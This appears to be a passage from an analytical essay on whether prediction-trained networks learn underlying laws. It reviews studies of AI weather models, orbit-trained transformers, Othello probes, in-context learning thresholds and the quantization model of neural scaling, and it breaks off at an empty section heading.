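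*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) compared Pangu-Weather with physics-based models on tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted the storms' paths better overall, but it did worse than the physics-based models on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Cyclones in general look like much less of a weak point for newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested three of these models, including Google DeepMind's GenCast, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models had a larger advantage over the leading physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But most cyclones resemble earlier ones, so this tests skill on rare weather more than on unprecedented weather. The models' storm intensities also stayed close to those in the reanalysis, even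 after further training on a different dataset. This fits the suspicion that the models reproduce the range of storms they were first trained on.

Training a network to minimise average loss does little to correct its errors on such storms. A cyclone 500 kilometres across covers about 0.04% of the Earth's surface, so even a large error there barely changes a global average. A network may fail on these storms because learning how they work would barely improve its score, or would not improve it at all if its data contain none, rather than because of noise or chaos. Its performance would then level off at narrow competence, as the sceptics predict, even though there is still physics left to learn.

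### What a fair test would need

Defenders of the claim can reply that all of these runs used very little computation, and that a language model trained with so little would not look much like a general intelligence either. One pass through the AstroPT images with the largest network takes about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what it took to train Llama 3 70B. The largest AION-1 model trained on 288 specialised chips for three and a half days, which even at the chips' theoretical peak speed is only about 1% of the Llama figure.

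They can also say that the data are a narrow selection. AstroPT was trained on single snapshots of galaxies in three colours, each centred on the galaxy. AION-1's data were far more varied, but Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their brightness limits and their way of matching surveys may favour bright, isolated objects. Converting images and spectra into tokens also discards some information. Far more data exist. Smith and colleagues calculate that the Vera Rubin Observatory will record over 12 billion patches of sky a night, more than AstroPT's whole training set, and that a European satellite mission produces over six trillion patches of the Earth's surface every five days.

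The reply is strong against the claim that AstroPT's plateau marks the point where models can learn nothing more from the night sky. It is weaker against the AION-1 results on stellar age, where a different design reached the same score and only better measurements improved it. More patches also don't necessarily mean more to learn. Offner (2026), in *AI Reaches for the Stars*, describes the enormous data files that radio telescopes are starting to produce as often "noisy and signal-sparse", and epiplexity was invented because the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its learnable structure. The satellite images are also not purely physical data, since they show cities and farms.

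A fair test would need recordings that keep the time dimension and as much of the raw signal as possible, with enough data to train networks at language-model scale. It would compare several sizes of at least two network designs, all scored with log loss on the same held-out data. Repeated observations would give an independent estimate of the noise, and separate scores for each lead time would show when chaos begins to limit prediction. Without these, a plateau could again have any of the three causes.

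The test should hold back whole kinds of event as well as randomly chosen examples. For weather, that means the strongest storms. Real ones are scarce, but *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) shows how to generate more. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and Hakim and Agrawal searched for small changes to its starting conditions that would send it on a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's, and the method also worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Storms like these could extend a test set, but a physics-based simulation would have to confirm them first, because they could reflect errors in the model that generated them.

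Finally, researchers would have to test the networks on problems outside the domain, at sizes both below and above the plateau. AstroPT's probes stopped at the plateau, and every task for AION-1 was about stars or galaxies. Researchers could use an unrelated problem, such as continuing a number pattern, and compare the trained networks with untrained ones. If the trained networks learned the new problem faster, and their advantage grew with size, this would support the claim in a way that the loss curves and astronomy scores cannot.

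## Checking whether an accurate predictor has learned the law: planetary orbits

AI weather models can forecast better than physics-based ones without having learned the physics, but nobody can write down everything a weather network should have learned. Planetary orbits are a cleaner test because the law of gravity is one short equation, researchers can simulate as many orbits as they like without measurement noise, and there are two well-understood ways to predict a planet's next position.

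### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Kepler's method is geometric. A planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. To predict the planet's position, one fits an ellipse to its past positions and continues around it. Newton's method uses forces. The star gives the planet an acceleration

a = −GM r / |r|³

where r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and G is a constant. Given the planet's present position and velocity, one calculates the pull, moves the planet a small step, and repeats.

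For a single planet orbiting a heavy star, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same predictions, but only Newton's law also covers falling apples, the tides and the planets' pull on one another. A predictor could also use neither. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which an inventor presents Emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network fitted to Brahe's readings of Mars. The machine fits one smooth curve to the planet's longitudes and another to its latitudes, and its model contains neither a Sun nor an ellipse.

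### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which of these a network learns. They simulated solar systems with one to ten planets and a star of half to five times the Sun's mass. Each sequence had 1,000 observations, taken either a week or six months apart. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the team divided this range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) to predict the next position.

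The transformer predicted orbits very well, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that always repeats the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, when the transformer took its own predictions as input, the error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

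The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other because it is tiny next to the star's. The team calculated each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at a given time. So every orbit in the training data was a perfect ellipse, and a network could in principle reach the lowest possible loss using Kepler's geometry alone.

### How the inductive bias probe works

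More than one method can produce accurate predictions here, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learns something new. Any learner has to guess how a few examples extend to new cases, and those guesses reveal its inductive bias. A physicist who sees a few values that depend on a planet's motion will look for a rule based on mass, position and velocity. If the network has a Newtonian world model, its guesses should depend on the same quantities.

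The probe is easiest to follow in the team's simplest example, a walker on a line with five positions. The training sequences list the walker's moves, which are left, right or stay, and the walker's position is the state. Starting from position 1, "right, right, stay" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3, so they are different sequences with the same state. The probe then goes as follows:

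1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences ending at the same position get the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Have the copy predict labels for sequences it was not fine-tuned on.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original network each time.

A few examples may not determine every label, so the team used two scores instead of marking these predictions right or wrong. The first measures how often the copies give two sequences the same label when they end in the same state. The second measures how often they give different labels to sequences that end in different states. Both are needed because a network that always answers 1 gives matching labels to sequences that end in the same state, but also to those that don't. The team scaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better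 than an uninformative guess.

Planets can be in infinitely many states, so the orbital version of the test measures how close the predictions are. Each state consists of six numbers that give the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team again made 100 small datasets, labelling each example with a weighted sum of the six numbers and using different weights for each dataset. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for many pairs of new examples. They did the same with an "oracle", a simple model that received the six numbers directly. If the network generalises from the Newtonian state, pairs that get similar predictions from the oracle should also get similar predictions from the network.

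They were not. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

### Five laws of gravity

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict force directly, using the eight planets of our solar system and giving it the true force on the planet at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. An oracle with the same labels did well by looking up the two labelled points with the most similar states, so there were enough examples for a learner that used the right quantities.

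In a larger test, the team fine-tuned the network on about 10,000 solar systems to predict the strength of the force. They then took five random samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies, and ran symbolic regression on each. Symbolic regression is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Under the true law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each galaxy, including cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search recovered the true law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions.

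The result establishes that the network was not using the inverse-square law, even after fine-tuning on thousands of solar systems. I would not conclude that it had learned five other laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and predictions that follow no simple law will tend to give a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it constructed a new law each time.

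The team also tried an easier version, with two bodies of similar mass in each system. Both bodies move visibly in such a system, which gives the network more information about their masses. The probe result was still poor, and in the recovered formula the force fell exponentially with distance.

They also tested three language models that were among the best in mid-2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. It had to fill in the missing strengths without being told that the numbers were forces. The masses don't change within a solar system, so anyone who recognised the inverse-square law could have worked out the missing values from a single example. Most of the models' answers were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the text all three were trained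 on, so knowing the law from text was not enough for them to recognise where it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### What a network keeps when the next move is all that counts

Vafa and colleagues ran the same probe on the walker and on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing tiles on 64 squares. The networks saw only lists of moves. After training, the top prediction of every network was a legal Othello move more than 99% of the time. The table gives the scores for three designs, before and after training on next-step prediction. (Unlike a transformer, the LSTM and Mamba-2 read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running summary of it.)

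| Network | Walker: same state treated alike | Walker: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
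| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With the walker, training clearly helped the LSTM and Mamba-2, though all the designs scored lower as the number of positions increased from two to five. In Othello, all three trained networks were worse than their untrained versions at telling different boards apart.

The team attributes this to the networks lumping together boards with the same legal moves. Two quite different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict a legal move can confuse them and still do well. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at telling boards apart when they had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often put tiles in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right.

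This counts against the Causes premise, according to which a predictor can keep improving only by representing what produced the data. In Othello, the board determines the legal moves, but a network can predict those moves well with only a rough representation of the board.

A network that does poorly on the probe can still have learned a good deal that helps with new questions about the same game. When the team fine-tuned the transformer to identify which player had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not first learned to predict moves. Designs that did better on the probe also tended to do better on these questions, but the comparison covers only five designs.

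### A map with the neighbours scrambled

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) argued that the orbital network failed largely because of how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Cutting a coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, removes the information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Each token starts out as a random list of 768 numbers, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike, on average, than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

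Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and checked whether a linear formula could recover each token's true coordinate from the 768 numbers the network uses to represent it. The formula explained about 86% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.86). After 20 billion tokens of training, the network's map of coordinates was roughly right, but the fine detail was badly scrambled, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Gravitational force depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately without a good map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have stored a better map in a form that a linear formula can't read.

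To see what makes a good map emerge, they trained small networks on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line. They varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V, and found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

With 100,000 tokens and 128 bins, D^(−1.15) is about 0.0000018 and V^(1.33) is about 635, which gives an error of 0.0006. With 1,024 bins, the error is 0.009, about 16 times larger, and reducing it to 0.0006 would take about 11 times as much data. Coarser bins therefore give a better map, but they limit how precisely the network can represent a position.

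The formula does not hold for the original experiment. With 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted it to runs with at most about 100,000 tokens and 1,024 bins. When they scaled up to 100 million tokens with 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed markedly. If the same is true for orbits, more data alone would not easily have repaired the map.

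### Two positions or a hundred

Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, but the predictions were worse. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors that build up as the network generates an orbit. During training, the network always continues a perfectly accurate history, but when it generates an orbit, it builds on its own slightly wrong outputs. The errors grow until the predicted planet falls into its star or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network less sensitive to such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat those that used tokens at every data size the team tried.

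These networks had learned Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues then changed how many past positions the network could see and checked how well a linear formula could read various quantities from its internal activity:

| Quantity | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

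The network represented the ellipse almost perfectly when given a hundred positions, and the force almost perfectly when given two. Between those lengths, the ellipse became steadily easier to read from the network as the number of positions grew, and the force became steadily harder.

It is easy to see why two positions would lead to forces. If a planet was at r₁ one step ago and is now at r₂, its next position is approximately

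r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a × Δt²

where Δt is the time between steps. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 in units where GM is 1, with the team's time step of 0.2. If the planet has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration towards the star is 1, which moves it back by 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), and this is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees only the first two positions knows everything here but the acceleration, so it has to supply the acceleration itself.

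The team's data made this easier because GM was 1 for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues used, the star's mass varied by a factor of ten. Calculating how sharply a planet's path bends, and from that how heavy the star is, takes at least three positions, so a network limited to two could not have predicted those orbits accurately. The Newtonian network had learned how force varies with distance around one star, which is only part of Newton's law.

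The networks with longer histories predicted better. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. A team that cared only about prediction would therefore have chosen the long history and ended up with a network that fitted Kepler's ellipses. To get one that calculated Newtonian forces, the researchers had to withhold useful information from the network and accept worse predictions.

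### Was the original network a Keplerian?

Ziming Liu, the first author, goes further in his commentary on the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*. He argues that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues did have a world model, which was Kepler's. He notes that people can catch a ball without knowing Newton's equations. He also argues that several world models may predict planetary motion equally well, and that if prediction is the only task, nothing in the data can be used to distinguish them.

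This last point seems right, but the evidence that the original network was Keplerian is thin. The networks in which Liu and colleagues found ellipses received ordinary numbers as input and trained with noise. The original network had only a scrambled map. (Liu admits in the commentary that he has "swept tokenization details under the rug".)

Having learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's would also not fully explain the network's result on the probe. For a given star, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa. Two planets in nearly the same Newtonian state are therefore at nearly the same place on nearly the same ellipse. A network that had learned Kepler's laws well should treat them alike, but the original network often did not. It seems more likely that it had learned a patchwork of rules that worked well for predicting the next position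 and poorly for anything else. That would make it more like the machine for Rudolf II in *A Model of Understanding* than like Kepler.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much can be repaired while keeping the tokens. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and trained transformers of about the same size on 100,000 simulated orbits. In some runs, the network also had to report the planet's angular momentum during training, a quantity that combines mass, distance and sideways speed and stays constant along an orbit. This extra task cut the average squared error over the next 128 positions from 1.08 to 0.14 squared astronomical units. The size of the gain is uncertain because the three runs without the extra task differed enormously, but the task helped in every matched pair, including when the team extended the comparison to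 five pairs.

Some of this benefit may have come from the information in the labels. When Christou and colleagues gave both kinds of network the velocities and masses as inputs, the errors were 0.23 and 0.14, and the extra task helped in only three of five pairs.

Learning forces was harder. The team fine-tuned their networks on 25 labelled forces per orbit and compared the predicted directions with the true ones, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The plain network scored 0.34, and the best of nine versions scored 0.54. That version's inputs gave each planet's position relative to its star, and it was also trained to predict how its own internal representation of the planet would change from one frame to the next. Its score is still poor, because the force always points straight at the star. Each version was trained only once for this test. More accurate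 forecasts also did not always follow the physics more closely, since angular momentum drifted more in the version with the smallest position error than in a version with three times the error.

### Recovering gravity from thirty years of orbits

Three years before the probe, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) extracted Newton's law from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They used the paths of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for checking.

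Their network computed a quantity for each pair of bodies, added these up for each body, and divided the total by a number specific to that body to get its acceleration. This copies Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, so the pairwise quantity acts as a force and the body's own number acts as its mass. The team also built in the third law by making the force of A on B equal and opposite to the force of B on A. They did not give the network the masses or the way the force depends on distance.

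After training, the researchers ran a symbolic regression on the part of the network that calculated the force. The search tried more than a hundred million formulas, and the one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity was m₁m₂/r², multiplied by a constant. The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers replaced the network with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did.

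This shows that the orbits contain enough information to identify the law, at least for a learner that starts with the right assumptions. The team assumed two of Newton's three laws, used only relative positions, rotated the data at random so that no direction was special, and expressed distances as logarithms. They say the result was possible only because of such choices. The data also already contained some physics, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a physical model fitted to observations.

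Vafa and colleagues used simulated orbits and did not build Newton's laws into their network, and it did not learn a law. The main difference between their work and that of Lemos and colleagues is what the designers built in. Liu and colleagues built in less than Lemos and colleagues did, only continuous space, some noise and a short memory, and their network learned a representation of force but no formula. In all three cases, the kind of model that resulted depended on the designers' choices rather than on the accuracy of the predictions.

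Lemos and colleagues' mass estimates were worst for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor, so its mass doesn't change its own acceleration and can be inferred only if the planet noticeably moves something else. In the main simulation of Vafa and colleagues, planets had no effect on anything, so even someone who knew Newton's laws perfectly could not have worked out their masses from the positions. Because the state in the probe included mass, this is a fair criticism of the main result. But the forces predicted for our own solar system were poor even though the team had rescaled them so that the planet's mass made no difference, and the version with two similar bodies also failed.

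### Orbits that would reward Newton

A recording of orbits could be designed so that Newton's law predicts it better than a fitted ellipse does. Planets pull one another slightly off their ellipses, and astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by calculating what could be disturbing the orbit of Uranus. In a simulation that includes these pulls, fitting a single ellipse leaves an error that calculating the forces would remove. Similarly, Liu's first suggestion for making networks learn Newtonian physics is to train them on more varied tasks, including chaotic systems, where continuing a curve fails to predict the motion.

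The recording would also have to be precise enough to capture the disturbances between planets. Each of the 7,000 bins was about 2.1 million kilometres wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Many of the disturbances are much smaller than that and would hardly affect the loss.

Nobody in these studies ran the full test, with a plain transformer, precise data and planets that disturb each other. That test is worth running because the existing results only partly undermine the Causes premise. A predictor gains nothing from knowing about forces when orbits are perfect ellipses, so its failure to learn them there doesn't show whether it would learn them if they improved its predictions. The results are much stronger evidence against the view that understanding follows from accuracy. Vafa is cautious about what this means for networks trained on chemistry or biology,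 where nobody knows the underlying law, which makes it harder to check whether a network has learned it. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

### Would a Newtonian network be general?

A transformer trained only on planetary positions would pass the full test if it calculated forces correctly for every mass and distance. It would then have learned a law that also governs tides, falling apples and colliding galaxies. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right mechanism would handle situations unlike anything in its training data, but they did not test this.

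A network may contain the law and still be unable to apply it beyond the solar system it was trained on. Lemos and colleagues point out that their formula could model the motions of a galaxy but the network they extracted it from could not, because the network was accurate only for inputs resembling its training data. Applying the law to the rest of the universe depended on people who extracted the formula, recognised it, and knew where else it would apply.

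Even a network that could take that step itself would have general expertise only in gravity, far short of general intelligence in the sense under dispute. Newton could have learned to prove theorems or diagnose patients because he could already look for laws before he found this one. The orbit experiments provide very little training in this ability. The law is the same in every sequence, and only a few numbers vary, such as the star's mass and the size and shape of each orbit. To predict an orbit, the network has to learn little on the spot beyond estimating these numbers from the first few positions.

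## Counting the different tasks hidden in the data

The objection from task diversity is that many other streams, like recordings of orbits, give a network little practice at learning. When a stream contains only a few tasks, a network can store a solution for each. Every extra solution takes up more of the network, while a method for working out solutions takes up the same amount however many tasks there are. A child can memorise the answers to ten multiplication problems, but with ten thousand it is easier to learn to multiply.

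A network that has such a method can do in-context learning: it can pick up a new task from examples in the input without changing its weights. A language model does this when it sees a few nouns from an invented language with their plurals and then forms the plural of another noun. The transformer that Finzi and colleagues trained also did this when it estimated the hidden entries of a probability table that was new in every sequence. Most recordings contain far more repetition than that, so it matters how many tasks a network has to see before it stops storing solutions.

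### Storing solutions or working them out

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured this on a toy problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example contained eight random numbers and a result, calculated by multiplying each number by its weight, adding the products, and adding some noise. A transformer saw a sequence of up to 16 examples from one task and had to predict each result from its eight numbers and the earlier examples. The team drew a fixed pool of tasks at random, trained the transformer on 128 million sequences from that pool, and tested it on tasks outside the pool.

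This problem has two ideal strategies. A memoriser compares the examples with every task in the pool and answers according to the tasks that fit best. A solver ignores the pool and calculates the weights from the examples using ridge regression, a standard method.

Suppose there is just one weight, the pool contains the weights 1 and 4, and a new task has the weight 2. The examples show that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4. The weight 1 fits these badly, but 4 fits them much worse, so the memoriser settles on 1 and predicts 3 for an input of 3. The solver estimates the weight as (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 1.9, and predicts 5.7. The right answer is 6. (The 0.25 is the size of the noise in the experiment, and it pulls the estimate slightly towards zero.)

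With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the transformer behaved like the memoriser, doing as well as possible on tasks it had seen but poorly on new ones. With larger pools it increasingly resembled the solver. Raventós and colleagues report a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same pool made the transformer more like the memoriser if the pool was below that threshold, and more like the solver if it was above. Above the threshold, the transformer also handled new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

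This is a problem for the claim that ever better prediction leads to generality. The memoriser has the lowest achievable loss on the training tasks at every pool size. A perfect predictor of this data therefore could not have done new tasks properly, and the transformer became more general by predicting the training tasks less than perfectly.

The threshold also depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the team doubled the number of weights per task, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds that larger problems require more tasks. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to store solutions. So making a network bigger without adding variety to its data can shift it back towards storing solutions, at least up to a point.

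### Is the number of tasks what matters?

Later work has mostly confirmed the split and changed the explanation of it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same two strategies in regression, in labelling items, and in guessing the contents of urns from the balls drawn so far. They describe the competition between the strategies with a formula:

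log-odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memoriser's loss is than the solver's, and C is a penalty for how much more complicated the memoriser is. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the network learns from evidence. Early in training, C outweighs the difference in loss, and the network behaves more like the solver. As N grows, the memoriser's lower loss counts for more and may eventually outweigh C. Adding tasks raises C because it lengthens the memoriser's list while the solver stays as simple as before.

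After fitting three constants, Wurgaft and colleagues could predict the networks' outputs very accurately. Their account amounts to a small-scale version of the Economy premise, that handling many cases takes the fewest resources with a general method. The premise seems to hold here if there are enough tasks and training doesn't go on too long.

Studies disagree about how long a network can train before it goes back to memorising. Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, further training only brought the network closer to the solver, even when they trained a small transformer four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift back towards memorising even with many tasks, though the time this took grew faster than the number of tasks and might become infinite. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) also hypothesises that above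 some number of tasks, a network would never switch back. In a model of documents generated from a set of topics, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) finds that the general solution comes first, lasts longer when there are more topics, and then gives way to a specialised one.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, dispute the count. They argue that a learner first picks up simple statistics of the training tasks, such as their average and how widely they spread in each direction, and that these are enough to approximate the solver. It starts to memorise only when it picks up the finer statistics that distinguish one pool of tasks from another, so on this view the solver is a memoriser that hasn't finished learning.

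To test this, they trained a simple non-transformer network on four tasks with three weights each. They placed the tasks at the corners of a tetrahedron, so that the average was zero and the spread was the same in every direction. The network generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had not begun to memorise after a billion samples. They also trained transformers on pools of 256 tasks. Those trained on ordinary random pools generalised and then memorised, but a transformer trained on a pool adjusted to remove one of the finer statistics kept generalising throughout training.

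A few well-spread tasks can therefore be more useful than thousands of random ones. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) makes a related change, measuring diversity by the regions the tasks cover, and reports generalisation to regions absent from training. This means that the number of planets or storms in a physical recording is a poor measure of its diversity.

In all the regression experiments, however, a "new task" is a new set of weights for the same kind of problem. A transformer above the threshold can solve unfamiliar regressions, but the experiments did not show that it could do anything else. They support the mechanism behind the objection but leave open whether variety across different kinds of problems works the same way.

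### Rare items and bursts

A year before the regression study, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, investigated which statistical features of data bring out in-context learning. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then one more character for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. But in some sequences, called "bursty", the final character had already appeared three times among the eight, so the network could instead find the label in the sequence. The test used two characters the network had never seen, with four examples of each and randomly assigned labels.

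In-context learning emerged only when the data contained many different characters and they appeared in bursts. It grew stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the team reached by rotating and flipping images. Giving each character several possible labels or more varied handwriting also helped, because both made the labels harder to memorize.

In most runs, networks that were good at looking up answers in the context were bad at recalling stored ones. The exception was when each character's frequency was proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that a few characters were very common and most were rare. Words in natural languages roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The network then stored the common characters and still learned unfamiliar ones from context. Recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, never learned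 from context in these experiments.

The trade-off between the two abilities may be weaker than it first looked. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found that bursts in image data slowed the storing of labels early in training but did not affect it by the end. Rare tasks also have a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that a heavier tail of rare tasks helps a network with unfamiliar ones but makes it generalise worse when training data are limited.

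*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used ordinary text to make the idea of a burst more precise. An induction head is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed it. These heads did not form when the training passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of words. In artificial data, pairs that repeated often and reliably were enough for the heads to form, and the distribution of common and rare items mattered only in borderline cases. But copying is a very simple form of in-context learning. On real language tasks, *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that the examples in the input must also differ from one another, or the network may copy their labels indiscriminately.

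Chan and colleagues point out that none of these features requires human language. A sky survey contains common stars and very rare explosions, and an exploding star stays visible for many nights. But preparing the data can remove these bursts. AstroPT's input is a single galaxy, so two examples of a rare type never appear in the same input, and the network can't learn about the second from the first.

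### Skills in order of use

Even a data stream that favours in-context learning may eventually provide nothing new to learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a way to think about when this happens. They propose that prediction breaks down into separate skills and facts, called quanta, that a network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the share of predictions that depend on the k-th skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then the loss that could still be removed after learning n skills is proportional to 1/n^α.

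If α = 1, the shares are proportional to 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is about 1.645, so 61% of predictions depend on the first skill and 15% on the second. After the network has learned the first 100 skills, about 0.6% of predictions still depend on a skill it hasn't learned. If lacking the required skill adds 2 bits to the loss on a prediction, the average loss is then 0.012 bits above the floor, and more skills always remain to be learned.

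A stream with only 100 skills has nothing left to learn at that point, so more data or a bigger network can't improve the predictions. Early in training, though, it would be hard to distinguish from the endless stream. After ten skills have been learned, 5.2% of predictions in the 100-skill stream need a skill that hasn't been learned, compared with 5.8% in the endless stream.

Learning the rare skills also takes a lot of data. If a network needs 1,000 examples of each skill, it takes about 16 million predictions to learn the 100th most common skill and about 1.6 billion to learn the 1,000th, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data.

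Michaud and colleagues first checked the model on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly, but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. In language models, the way loss fell with model size implied that the frequency of the kth most common skill in text is proportional to about 1/k^1.08. They also made a rough attempt to identify the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 predictions according to how each would change the network's weights. This gave 1/k^1.24, with an uncertainty in the exponent of at least 0.2. The table shows how much the exponent matters, assuming that the list of skills never ends.

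| Skills learned | Still unlearned, 1/k² | Still unlearned, 1/k^1.24 | Still unlearned, 1/k^1.083 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 50% | 78% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 17% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 10% | 44% |

Either estimate for text leaves far more to learn than 1/k² does, which fits the view that predicting text keeps requiring more skills. But the amounts left to learn under the two estimates differ by more than a factor of two after 100 skills and more than a factor of four after 10,000.

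The model is also a simplification. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may be gradual and that some skills probably depend on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises this dependence between skills as an objection to the model. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps.

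A bigger problem for the dispute about general intelligence is that the model counts a fact and a method as one skill each. Learning an endless supply of rare surnames would keep lowering a network's loss without making it any better at new tasks. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law for text from the way vocabulary and entropy grow as a text gets longer, and lists no assumptions about reasoning. A loss curve that keeps falling is therefore weak evidence that a network keeps acquiring general abilities.

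### Orbits, weather and text

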